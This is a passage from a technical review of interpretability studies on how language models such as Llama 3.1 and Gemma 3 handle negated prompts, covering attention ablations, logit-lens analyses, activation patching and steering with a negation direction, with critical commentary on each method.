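| Llama 3.1 | 98.8 | 54.6 | 95.5 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 97.8 | 52.8 | 95.8 |

In another check, they replaced the answers with arbitrary words and recalculated the average change in the gap 500 times for each model. The real answers produced a larger change than the arbitrary ones (p < 0.002).

High sensitivity is still a modest result, because even a small rise in the gap counts. Some of the rise may also come from the affirmative prompt, where "indeed" stresses that the animal is an amphibian and could push the model towards "frog" more than a plain sentence would. A third version with neither word would show how much of the difference comes from "not".

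### Switching off attention in the later layers

To find out what keeps negative accuracy low, Zhou and colleagues used attention sink ablation, which lets the heads at the answer position attend only to that position and the first token. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 5% to its own position and 25% to words such as "not" and "amphibian", the ablation reduces the 25% to zero and raises the other two weights to 93% and 7%. The head can then no longer bring information about the negated concept to the answer position.

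The method relies on the first token being a harmless place to attend to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added very little to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024) similarly describes the first token as a store for surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the head's output. Attending to the first token is therefore a better-supported default than setting a head to zero, although it may not work equally well for every head in Llama or Mistral.

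The researchers applied the ablation to every layer from a starting layer through the last, and repeated this for every starting layer. The MLP layers ran normally. For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream at each layer, skipping all later attention and MLP layers. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Model | Best starting layer for ablation | Negative accuracy with ablation (%) | Best layer for logit lens | Negative accuracy with logit lens (%) |
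|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 21 of 32 | 68.7 | 21 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 17 of 32 | 67.8 | 30 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 of 42 | 66.1 | 27 | 59.7 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 18 of 32 | 65.9 | 17 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23 of 28 | 65.4 | 24 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 28 of 36 | 64.2 | 25 | 59.6 |

The ablation raised Llama's accuracy by 17 percentage points, from 50.5%, and Mistral's by 21 points, from 45.2%. In all six models, the best starting point for the ablation was in the second half of the layers. The logit lens gave lower scores than the ablation, most clearly in Llama, which suggests that the late MLP layers help the model answer negated prompts correctly once the late attention is ablated.

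At the best starting point, accuracy on positive prompts was already close to its normal level, so the ablated model still preferred "frog" when the prompt asked for an amphibian. This suggests that the higher score for "dog" on the negated prompt doesn't come only from losing the information about amphibians and defaulting to a common animal. By that layer, the answer position has received enough information for the model to treat the two prompts differently.

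The researchers chose the best starting layer on the same prompts they used to report accuracy, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would on new prompts. If the 648 prompts were independent, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about 2 points, but the four templates repeat the same 162 questions, so it may be closer to 4. The choice of layer can't plausibly explain gains of 17 and 21 points, but it matters more for Qwen3, which may have gained as little as 6.

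About a third of the negated prompts still fail after the ablation, so late attention explains only some of the errors. Yoon and colleagues attribute failures in other models to a correction that is too weak rather than to a competing shortcut. Calling late attention a "shortcut" is also an interpretation. In ordinary recall, attention heads at the answer position extract a fact from the subject, and heads that extract "frog" from "amphibian" would produce the same pattern if "not" failed to suppress them. Because the ablation blocks attention to nearly all tokens, it does not show which words the late heads read from. Blocking attention only to "amphibian" in those layers would be a more specific test.

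### A dip in accuracy during training

An accuracy of about 50% could come from guessing, or from a strong preference for affirmative answers that negation overcomes half the time. To decide between these, Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. Negative accuracy fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50%, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong answers for part of its training. The model was already sensitive to negation early in training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut attention formed early too.

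The dip could also arise without any special attention heads. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found a similar U-shaped curve when they compared language models of different sizes. Each of their questions offers two answers, such as "love" and "marriage" for "Child does not want?", where "marriage" is correct. They separately measured how well GPT-3 models answered plain questions and how well the models distinguished those from negated ones. The first ability improved steadily with size, whereas the second stayed low and then rose steeply. Until that rise, a larger model did worse on negated questions because it knew more answers to the plain questions and gave the same answers to the negated ones.

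The same reasoning can apply to a single model during training. Suppose it knows a share k of the affirmative answers and guesses on the rest, and "not" overturns a share u of the answers it knows. Its negative accuracy is then

(1 − k) / 2 + k × u

At the start, k is 0 and accuracy is 50%. If the model has learned 80% of the answers but "not" overturns only 10% of them, accuracy falls to 18%. Once the model has learned 95% and "not" overturns half of them, accuracy is back at 50%, although the model is no longer guessing on most prompts. This account also fits the early sensitivity, since "not" can raise the gap without making it positive. To link the dip to late attention, researchers would have to repeat the ablation on the saved versions of OLMo 2 and check whether the ablation starts to help as accuracy falls.

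### From "not" to attention around layer 14

Zhou and colleagues next traced how Llama and Mistral arrive at correct answers. They first took the residual stream at the last token of the negated concept, such as "amphibian", and reduced each layer's vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on prompts left out of the training.

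By then, attention must have carried information about the preceding words to the position of "amphibian". This doesn't show that the model has formed the concept "not an amphibian", because a trace of either "not" or "indeed" would be enough for the classifier. Kletz and colleagues found that words such as "house" and "often" also leave detectable traces in nearby words.

The researchers applied path patching and attention sink ablation to small groups of neighbouring layers to find where the information needed for the answer reaches the answer position. In path patching, they counted how often attention outputs from the affirmative prompt changed the model's preference from the alternative answers to the affirmative ones.

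The ablation is easier to interpret than the patching because it removes information without adding any from another prompt. A patched output can carry over support for "frog" from the affirmative run, so a changed preference need not mean that the model has lost information about negation.

Both methods pointed to the middle layers. In Llama, ablating attention around layer 14 sharply reduced negative accuracy. Ablating it around layer 17 raised accuracy, consistent with the earlier experiment, and ablating much later layers made little difference. Mistral showed the same general pattern. In Llama, the attention that helps with negation is therefore only about three layers away from the attention that works against it.

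Yoon and colleagues found independent evidence for this location. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is not the capital of India?" and subtracted the average effect of negation from the vector at the answer position. This shifted the answer gap most at layer 13 and had no clear effect at layer 24. The two studies used different prompts and interventions, so their agreement makes it less likely that layer 14 stands out because of one test set.

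In their patching experiments, Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several answers instead of using one pair. They say that this made the important layers easier to find and ensured that those layers mattered for a concept rather than for one word. The evidence for layer 14 therefore does not come from exactly the same measure as the improvement from 50.5% to 67.8%.

The interventions mostly switched off whole attention layers. Each attention layer in Llama has 32 heads, some of which may help with negation while others have no effect or work against it. The researchers refer to "shortcut attention heads" around layer 17 but do not identify individual ones. The drop around layer 14 also does not show that those layers read from "amphibian". They could partly read from "not" directly, and a test that blocks one word at a time could distinguish these possibilities.

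### Reading "solid" from "not gas"

An attention layer could be necessary for negation because it suppresses the negated concept or because it supplies an alternative. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the answer position and found examples of attention supplying an alternative. The output promoted "solid" for things that are not gases, "America" for places not in Asia, and "inland" for places not near the ocean. The researchers conclude that the model constructs a positive representation of "not Y".

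To test this on the whole dataset, they took the ten tokens that each attention layer between 10 and 18 promoted most, and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to identify which were related to "not Y". More than 80% of the prompts had at least one such token. The matches were most frequent at layer 14, where ablation had done the most damage.

The 80% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Each prompt offers 90 tokens across nine layers, and one match is enough. If the labelling model wrongly accepted a token in 17% of layers, and its errors were independent, it would find a match for

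1 − 0.83⁹ ≈ 81%

of the prompts by chance. The true error rate is unknown, and errors in neighbouring layers are probably not independent. The instructions told the labelling model to leave out weak or speculative connections, but their worked example is generous. For "not biodegradable", it suggests that "commercial" could relate to "unnatural" and that "Remaining" could relate to "not decomposing".

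In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to find common themes among the tokens that MLP neurons promote. In GPT-2, the students matched 37% of the tokens to a theme, but they also matched 16% of the tokens from random vectors, which were included as a comparison.

The most informative control for negation would apply the same labels to the attention outputs on the affirmative prompts, to show how many of the matches depend on "not". "Solid" and "liquid" are related to "gas", so the attention output might promote them even after "indeed a gas". The peak at layer 14 is unlikely to come from labelling error alone, but it could still come from ordinary word association, because attention in this layer could promote related words on both prompts.

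Even if "solid" does depend on "not", the model could produce it in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues found that the step from "indeed Y" to "not Y" moves the vector at Y in roughly the same direction for different concepts. They therefore think it plausible that this vector is close to a sum of "Y" and "not". A head transforms the vectors it reads linearly, so with fixed attention weights it would turn such a sum into

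f(Y + not) = f(Y) + f(not)

The second part would be the same for "gas" and "Asia", which is the familiar problem with simple addition, so something non-linear has to combine the two parts.

MLP layers at the negated word could fully construct the negated concept, which the heads around layer 14 would then carry to the answer position. Alternatively, "not" could change the key at "gas" so that it attracts a head that turns the words it attends to into their opposites. Negation would then select an association that the model already stores. Elhelo and Geva found five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose weights produce antonyms. Patching the heads' attention weights separately from their values would help distinguish these possibilities.

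### Why the lens may miss suppression

Zhou and colleagues used the same procedure to look for suppression, this time asking the labelling model about the tokens with the lowest scores. When Y was "Europe", for example, these included "Europeans" and "europe". The labelling model found tokens related to Y for more than 30% of the prompts, again with a peak at layer 14. Heads that lower the score of the token they attend to, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, could produce this pattern. Because this figure is below the 80% for construction, the researchers conclude that Llama and Mistral use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

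The two percentages are hard to compare. For "not Y", the labelling model could accept opposites, incompatible categories and anything that strongly implied the absence of Y. When Y is "Europe", many words meet this description but few refer to Europe itself, so construction had more chances to produce a match.

The logit lens can also miss cases in which negation makes a layer support "frog" less. If the layer's contribution stays positive, "frog" will not appear among the lowest-scoring tokens. The 30% figure therefore covers only cases in which the output strongly suppresses Y, and it does not test whether negation weakens extraction.

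Biases in the logit lens add to the problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the lens's top-ranked tokens are hard to trust in early layers. These warnings apply only in part to the Llama evidence, which comes from middle layers and from attention outputs rather than the whole residual stream. But if the same irrelevant tokens tend to fill the bottom ten places on every prompt, words such as "Europe" may not appear there even when their scores have fallen. Subtracting the scores on the affirmative prompt from those on the negated one would remove any bias that is constant across prompts, and would also show which tokens lost support.

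The evidence from the order of events is less open to these objections. In Llama, the evidence of suppression peaks around layer 14, while the attention that favours affirmative answers acts around layer 17. Some of the support for "frog" is therefore added after the negation has influenced the answer position. If late suppression were the main mechanism, support for "frog" would build up first and later components would remove it. The experiments do not show how much support for "frog" was present before layer 14.

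### The MLP layers that promote fitting answers

Zhou and colleagues propose that MLP layers after layer 14 turn a concept such as "a substance that is not a gas" into suitable words, such as "solid". To identify these layers in Llama, they calculated how much each component contributes directly to the answer gap on the negated prompt, then subtracted its contribution in a comparison run. For example, an MLP layer that adds 0.8 to the gap after "not" and subtracts 0.4 after "indeed" would score 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

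They made one comparison with the affirmative prompt and another with the negated prompt under attention sink ablation. The MLP layers that ranked in the top ten in both comparisons fell roughly between layers 17 and 25. In the second comparison, these layers supported the alternative answer less when the ablation cut off information from other words, which links them to attention.

To see what the layers contribute, the researchers split their outputs into features with sparse autoencoders that others had already trained for Llama. They scored each feature with the same comparisons and listed the words that the best ones promote:

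| Negated concept | Word promoted by attention in the middle layers | Words promoted by an MLP feature |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Asia | America | England, London, USA, Paris, UK |
| Not gases at room temperature | solid | metal, silver, metallic |
| Not biodegradable | remaining | plastic, trash, litter, cleanup |

On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". These examples are more specific than the attention outputs. They also partly address the objection about ordinary association, because the researchers selected features that favour the alternative answer more on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one.

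Such clear cases were uncommon. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found features that promoted suitable words for 8 of them, with 13 interpretable features in total. For the other prompts, either the features had no clear meaning or the contribution lay in the part of the MLP output that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The model could process these prompts in the same way, but in a form that the autoencoders do not capture, or it could use a different process.

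The words that the selected features demoted were mostly uninterpretable, which the researchers take as further evidence that construction outweighs suppression. However, MLP layers seem to work mainly by promotion even without negation. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues (2022) examined cases in which an MLP layer displaced the top-ranked word. The neurons with the largest contributions still gave that word a slightly positive score on average, so it lost its place mainly because other words gained more. We would therefore expect a lack of clearly demoted words from MLP layers in general.

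The researchers also did not directly test the selected features' causal role by removing them to see whether the answer changed. The features' scores measure how they would contribute to the answer gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that many features from sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory. Removing the "Windows" feature on prompts about software that is not open source would show whether it affects the answer. Repeating the test on unrelated prompts that also favour "Windows" would show whether the feature's role depends on negation.

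In all four templates, the negated concept follows "not". The results may therefore not apply to prompts like "The capital of Spain is not", which give the model no word after "not" at which to build an alternative.

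## Gemma 3: the route from the negation word to the answer position

In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "not" comes before both the relation tokens ("the capital of") and the subject token ("Spain"), so attention can carry information about "not" to those tokens before any of it reaches the answer position. Yoon and colleagues traced this movement in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, Google's open 48-layer model. Their prompts vary far more than the four templates used for Llama and Mistral.

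### The benchmark

Yoon and colleagues built their prompts from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning, such as working out who someone's father-in-law is, and GQA and PTR ask about images. They used fixed grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, so a question could have up to four negated versions. The rules negated only the main question, not relative clauses.

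This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, whether it was unambiguous, and whether the negation applied to the whole statement. It rejected 17% of the pairs, which left 105,048. Of the pairs that failed the scope check, 84% used "never", because a question like "What is never the capital of India?" also refers to time. Three of the researchers judged 240 examples, and their majority verdict on scope matched GPT-5.6 Luna's on 85% of them.

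About two thirds of the pairs come from PopQA and PTR, and only 840 come from SynthWorlds. Most averages below weight the six benchmarks equally, so each SynthWorlds pair counts for much more than a PopQA pair.

### How often models repeat the affirmative answer

GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the answers. It first checked whether the model had answered the original question correctly, then whether it repeated that answer under negation, and finally whether a changed answer was of the right kind, such as a city. A changed answer did not have to be true. Luna therefore graded its own answers as well as the other models', but on a sample of Gemma's answers, its verdicts on repetition agreed with the human majority 98% of the time.

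| Model | Original question right (%) | Same answer under negation (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

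Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their figures cover only the four text benchmarks. The two commercial models are not their makers' strongest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the cheapest of its series, and Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) describes Sonnet 5 as a lower-priced model.

The rates also differ widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% of cases on GQA but 65% on SynthWorlds. Llama did worst on RippleEdits, at 86.5%. Its prompts are unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which closely resemble "The capital of Spain is not". Gemma 3 12B also did worse on these prompts than on PopQA's questions (69% vs. 42%), but Qwen3.5-9B did only slightly worse (47.5% vs. 44.6%).

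Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. Yoon and colleagues consider this surprising, because a model that can produce the answer should also be able to identify what to exclude. It is less surprising if "not" changes the answer gap by a similar amount however confident the model is. A change of 3 would turn a gap of −2 into +1, but a gap of −6 only into −3. The association varies in strength between models and does not show that confidence causes the repetition.

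Models also give certain answers more often than others under negation, which Yoon and colleagues call a negation bias. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will be correct for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions whose affirmative answer was the model's most frequent answer under negation with questions that had a different affirmative answer. Models changed their answer under negation less often in the first group in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. In one such comparison, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 34.2% of questions in the first group and 53.2% in the second.

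### Patching the contribution of one group of tokens

To trace the effect of the negation word, Yoon and colleagues divided each prompt into the negation word, the relation tokens, the subject tokens, the answer position and all other tokens. An attention layer's output at a position is a sum over everything its heads read, so it splits into one part per group. The part that position t reads from group G is

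c(G → t) = Σₕ Wₕ · Σₛ αₕ(t, s) vₕ(s)

Here αₕ(t, s) is the attention weight that head h gives token s, vₕ(s) is that token's value vector, and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. The inner sum runs over the tokens in the group and the outer sum over the heads in the layer. The researchers then remove this part from the layer's output o(t) and insert the matching part from the paired prompt:

o patched(t) = o(t) − c current(G → t) + c paired(G → t)

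Suppose the layer adds 3.0 to one number in the vector at the answer position, and 1.2 of that comes from the relation tokens. If these tokens contribute 0.5 in the affirmative run, the patched layer adds 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.3. The contributions from "Spain" and all other tokens stay the same.

The affirmative prompt has no negation word, so the matching part for that group is zero. Patching this zero into the negated run deletes what a position receives from "not". The other attention weights keep their values from the negated run, including any change caused by sharing attention with "not".

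For the other groups, the exchange changes the weights and the values together, so it does not show which of the two matters.

### The route through the layers

Yoon and colleagues applied each exchange to a window of four neighbouring layers, which they moved two layers at a time. They used the 1,540 validation pairs on which Gemma 3 12B had given a suitable alternative. The table shows the largest gap shift for each path, with layers numbered from 0.

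| From | To | Layers with the largest effect | Gap shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | Relation tokens | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| Relation tokens | Answer position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| Other tokens | Answer position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| Subject tokens | Answer position | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| Negation word | Answer position | Little effect in any window | 1.3 |

No single deletion undoes most of negation's effect. Suppose "not" moves the answer gap from −4 to +2. Deleting what the relation tokens receive from "not" in layers 8 to 11 would undo 15.1% of that change and lower the gap to about 1.1, so "Paris" would still score higher than "Madrid".

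The figures suggest that "not" first changes the vectors at "the capital of", which then affect the answer position in the middle layers. The direct path from "not" to the answer position contributes very little. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports the same order in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, where negation first combines with the relation information and then reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers. The route also resembles the first step that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which attention carries information about "not" to the position of the concept it negates.

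The path from the subject tokens peaks last. Yoon and colleagues attribute its effect mainly to a change in how much the answer position attends to "Spain", and less to changes in the information stored there. This path therefore seems to reflect a later response to negation rather than another route that carries information from "not" to the answer position.

As a group, all the other tokens affect the answer position as much as the relation tokens do, so the relation tokens are not the only intermediate stop. The other tokens include the question mark, which comes after "not" and can therefore store information about it. Punctuation can carry negation in other models. In CLIP's text encoder, much of the signal from "no" passes through the full stop. In Qwen3.5-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that their negation feature was active on the full stop in 107 of 150 negated English sentences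 and never in the affirmative versions.

Word order also limits the route. In "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the relation tokens come before "not", so their vectors are identical in the two runs and cannot carry information about it. The model must use another path for prompts like this one and "The capital of Spain is not", but the average over the six benchmarks does not show which path because it combines such prompts with ordinary questions.

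Yoon and colleagues caution that their results do not identify a single sequential circuit. Each figure comes from a separate intervention, and the paths can interact in later layers. "Not" may change the relation tokens in layers 8 to 11, and these tokens may affect the answer position in layers 22 to 25, without the second effect depending on the first. For example, heads in the later layers might attend more to "the capital of" because the answer position has already received information about the negation from the question mark. One could test the sequence by removing the information that the relation tokens read from "not" and then repeating the later exchange. If the first step causes the second, little of the 21.9% should remain.

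The sequence also comes only from the 1,540 pairs, about 15% of the validation set, for which Gemma answered the original question correctly and then gave a suitable alternative. The tracing therefore doesn't show what goes wrong when the model repeats "Madrid". The signal might fail to reach the relation tokens, or it might reach the answer position and have too little effect there.

### A shared signal at the answer position

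The information that reaches the answer position could already specify an alternative such as "Paris", or it could be a general signal that later layers use to find one. To test this, Yoon and colleagues took the vector at the answer position in the negated run, subtracted the corresponding vector from the affirmative run, and compared these differences across questions. A signal specific to "Paris" should give a different direction from one specific to "blue" or to a person's name.

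They averaged the differences over each benchmark's training pairs, and then across the six benchmarks, to get a mean difference d for each layer. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to d, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. A difference with exactly that similarity has 0.853², or about 73%, of its squared length along d.

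The similarity suggests a general signal, but the number may overstate how much the questions share. In the same model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one of the vector's several thousand coordinates accounted for 84% to 93% of the squared length of their negation directions. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average similarity between directions from different languages from 0.965 to 0.673. They measured this in layer 17 at the negated verb or adjective, so the drop could be larger or smaller at the answer position. Yoon and colleagues do not describe correcting for such a coordinate.

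Part of the shared direction d could also come from adding a word to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared "not" with "indeed", whereas most of Yoon and colleagues' affirmative prompts have no word in place of the negation. Measuring the difference between "What is indeed the capital of Spain?" and the plain question would show how much of d comes from inserting any word.

A stronger test is to remove the direction and see whether the answer changes. Yoon and colleagues replaced the vector h at the answer position of a negated prompt with

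h′ = h − βd

where β sets the strength. They did this after one layer and left every other position alone. If a prompt's own difference were exactly d, setting β to 1 would restore the affirmative vector at that position.

In Gemma 3 12B, the effect grew through the middle layers and was largest at about layer 25. At layer 24 with β = 1, the affirmative answer appeared in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The highest reported rate was 48.6%. The attention and MLP outputs in later layers also moved back towards their values in the affirmative run. This is direct evidence that the signal at the answer position (d, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal) causes some of the later changes.

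On average, the subtraction undid only 24.6% of negation's effect on the answer gap, which is enough to restore "Madrid" when "Paris" leads by a small margin. Possible reasons for the incomplete effect include the part of each question's difference that d does not capture and the traces of "not" that remain in the relation tokens and punctuation, where heads in later layers can read them.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limitation for other behaviours. Steering with the mean activation difference works better when the individual differences align more closely, but it still moved 29% to 43% of test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt wording. A high average similarity therefore does not guarantee the same effect on every question.

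Subtracting a large vector could also disturb the model in ways unrelated to negation. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this in translation, using random directions of the same length as their negation directions. These never added negation, and they removed it in at most 8% of sentences for any model and language. General damage also does not easily explain the restored answers in Gemma, because it would be unlikely to bring back "Madrid" in particular.

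### Weaker effects in Llama and Qwen

Yoon and colleagues repeated the subtraction in three other models, using each model's own mean difference and set of successful prompts. The table gives the results for β = 1 at one fixed layer per model. The last column gives the layer where the gap shift was largest when they tried every layer.

| Model | Fixed layer | Affirmative answer before subtraction (%) | Affirmative answer after subtraction (%) | Gap shift (%) | Best layer |
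|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 | 22.1 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 24.6 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 | −1.2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 18 |

The rates before subtraction are above zero even though the researchers selected prompts on which the models avoided the affirmative answer, so the change from that baseline is more informative than the final rate. By this measure, the subtraction had no effect in Llama at layer 24. In Qwen it restored about one answer in ten, although the average gap barely changed. The 95% confidence intervals for both gap shifts include zero.

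Much of Llama's result seems to come from the choice of layer. Layer 24 is halfway through Gemma 3 12B but three quarters of the way through Llama's 32 layers. Earlier layers in Llama may already have used the signal to change the prediction, so removing it at layer 24 would be too late. In a separate experiment on 368 pairs from PopQA and RippleEdits, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the signal at layer 14 and continued to do so while Llama generated its answer. The gap shift was 21.0%, but the affirmative answer appeared in only 21.3% of cases. Subtracting the signal therefore shifts Llama's preference but does not often change its answer.

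Changing the layer helped less in Qwen. At layer 16, the same experiment shifted the gap by 5.0% and produced the affirmative answer in 11.1% of cases. In Gemma 3 12B, the same procedure at layer 24 gave 32.3% and 56.6%, though on a different set of prompts.

Qwen does have a general direction for negation. Nguyen and colleagues computed mean differences at the first token of the negated verb or adjective and subtracted them while the models translated. This removed the negation from 93% of English sentences in Qwen3.5-9B, 91% in Llama 3.1 8B and 95% in Gemma 3 12B. They used layer 9 in Qwen, layer 10 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma, which are earlier than the layers in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

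Nguyen and colleagues also changed every token of the source sentence, while Yoon and colleagues changed only the answer position. If Qwen's later layers keep taking information about "not" from other words, a change at one position would have little effect. The tasks differ too. A translator only has to keep or drop the negation, but a model answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" must also find another city. Subtracting Qwen's negation direction from every word of such questions in an early layer would help separate these explanations.

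In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, probes could detect negation over a wide range of layers, but steering worked best in a much narrower range and became less effective towards the later layers they tested. Finding the negation signal in a new model therefore requires testing interventions across its layers, because neither a probe nor the best layer in Gemma identifies where the signal still affects the answer.

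## Gemma 3: the heads and neurons that change the answer

Once the negation signal reaches the answer position in Gemma 3 12B, the remaining layers have to change the prediction from "Madrid" to "Paris". Yoon and colleagues searched the layers after layer 24 for the attention heads and MLP neurons that make this change. They describe three roles: some heads extract less of "Madrid" from the subject, other heads support cities in general, and certain neurons favour a particular city such as "Paris". Their interventions show that a few hundred components have a large effect on the answer, but the results only partly fit the three roles.

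### Ranking heads and neurons

Yoon and colleagues ranked heads by how much their attention from the answer position changes under negation. If α(h) is the list of weights that head h gives to the tokens the two prompts share, the head's score is

S(h) = ‖α(h) negated − α(h) affirmative‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A head that moves 0.3 of its attention from "Spain" to "capital" scores √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The score doesn't measure the head's output, so a head can rank highly without affecting the answer.

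The same layers contain 353,280 neurons, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect with attribution patching:

S(j) = (m(j) negated − m(j) affirmative) × ∂g/∂m(j)

Here m(j) is the neuron's activation, g is the answer gap, and the derivative comes from the negated run. If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 under negation and the gap grows by 0.2 per unit of activation, the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so restoring the affirmative activation should lower the gap by about 0.4. Unlike the heads, the neurons are ranked by their estimated effect on the answer.

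The top 1% of neurons account for 39.7% of the total positive score, and the top 10% account for 75.5%. For heads, the figures are only 4.1% and 24.6%, so negation changes attention a little in many heads.

The neuron scores could be far from the true effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared such estimates with real patching for the connections inside a small model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to non-linear operations between the patched component and the output. For a single neuron, the largest part of the error is roughly

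½ × g″ × (change in m)²

where g″ measures how quickly the slope itself changes. Doubling the change in activation therefore quadruples this part of the error. Yoon and colleagues used the estimates only to choose neurons and then patched the chosen ones directly. This tests the chosen neurons, but not whether the ranking missed others that matter as much.

### Restoring the affirmative values

The main test used the top five heads (L31H12, L25H8, L31H13, L27H5 and L34H13) and the top 256 neurons. The researchers replaced these components' values at the answer position with those from the affirmative run, using 1,540 negated prompts that had not been used for selection. They did the same with random sets matched for the number of components in each layer. The table shows the change in each answer's log-probability and the gap shift.

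| Restored | Affirmative answer | Alternative answer | Gap shift (%) | Gap shift for random sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L31H13, only what it reads from the subject | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8 | not reported |
| Five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2 | 2.2 |

The model returned to its affirmative answer in 37.4% of cases with the heads restored, 43.6% with the neurons restored and 56.3% with both, compared with 4.6% without intervention. Restoring the heads moved the gap by 5.8, which multiplied the ratio of the affirmative answer's probability to the alternative's by about 320. This was only about a fifth of the shift that negation caused in these prompts, where the model had successfully switched answers.

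The separate effects add up to 46.1%, more than the 35.2% for both together. Neurons in later layers receive the heads' output, so restoring the heads probably also restores some of the neurons' activations.

In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neurons were just as distinctive, with a gap shift of 22.0% compared with −0.3% for random neurons. The heads were less distinctive, with a gap shift of 29.5% for five chosen heads and 12.0% for five random ones.

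A second experiment tested whether these components pass on the effect of the negation signal. Yoon and colleagues again subtracted the signal on prompts from PopQA and RippleEdits, but this time they set the chosen heads and neurons to the values they had in the negated run before the subtraction, as if the signal were still there. This cut the share of affirmative answers from 56.6% to 17.4% and the gap shift from 32.3% to 9.2%. The chosen components therefore restored about 70% of the signal's effect on the gap.

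The same experiment lowered the gap shift in the other models, from 29.4% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 4B, from 21.0% to 9.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.0% to 1.0% in Qwen3.5-9B. In all four models, the chosen components reduced the rate of affirmative answers more than random ones did.

### Heads that attend less to the subject

L31H13 attends strongly to "Spain" from the answer position on the affirmative prompt and much less on the negated one. Its output supports the right answer on affirmative prompts for several kinds of question, and negation reduces this support. This matches weakened extraction. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also reports reduced attention to subject tokens in later layers in Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

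The head does not seem to determine the replacement answer. On a question whose affirmative answer was "Red" and whose alternative was "Blue", the change in its output lowered variants of "Red" but raised words related to black.

However, restoring what L31H13 reads from the subject undoes only 0.8% of negation's effect, compared with 15.6% for all heads in layers 28 to 31 together. Weakened extraction therefore matters in Gemma 3, but it is spread over many heads, of which L31H13 is one clear example. The 21.4% for the five heads can't all count as weakened extraction, because that experiment restored what the heads read from every token, not just the subject.

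### Heads said to support the category

A second group of heads attends more to relation tokens such as "the capital of" under negation. According to Yoon and colleagues, these heads maintain support for cities in general while support for "Madrid" falls. The logit lens gives some evidence for this. On a colour question, the output of L26H3 promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". Across 36 examples, L25H8 raised the scores of possible answers to the same kind of question by 0.081 on affirmative prompts and by slightly less, 0.069, on negated ones.

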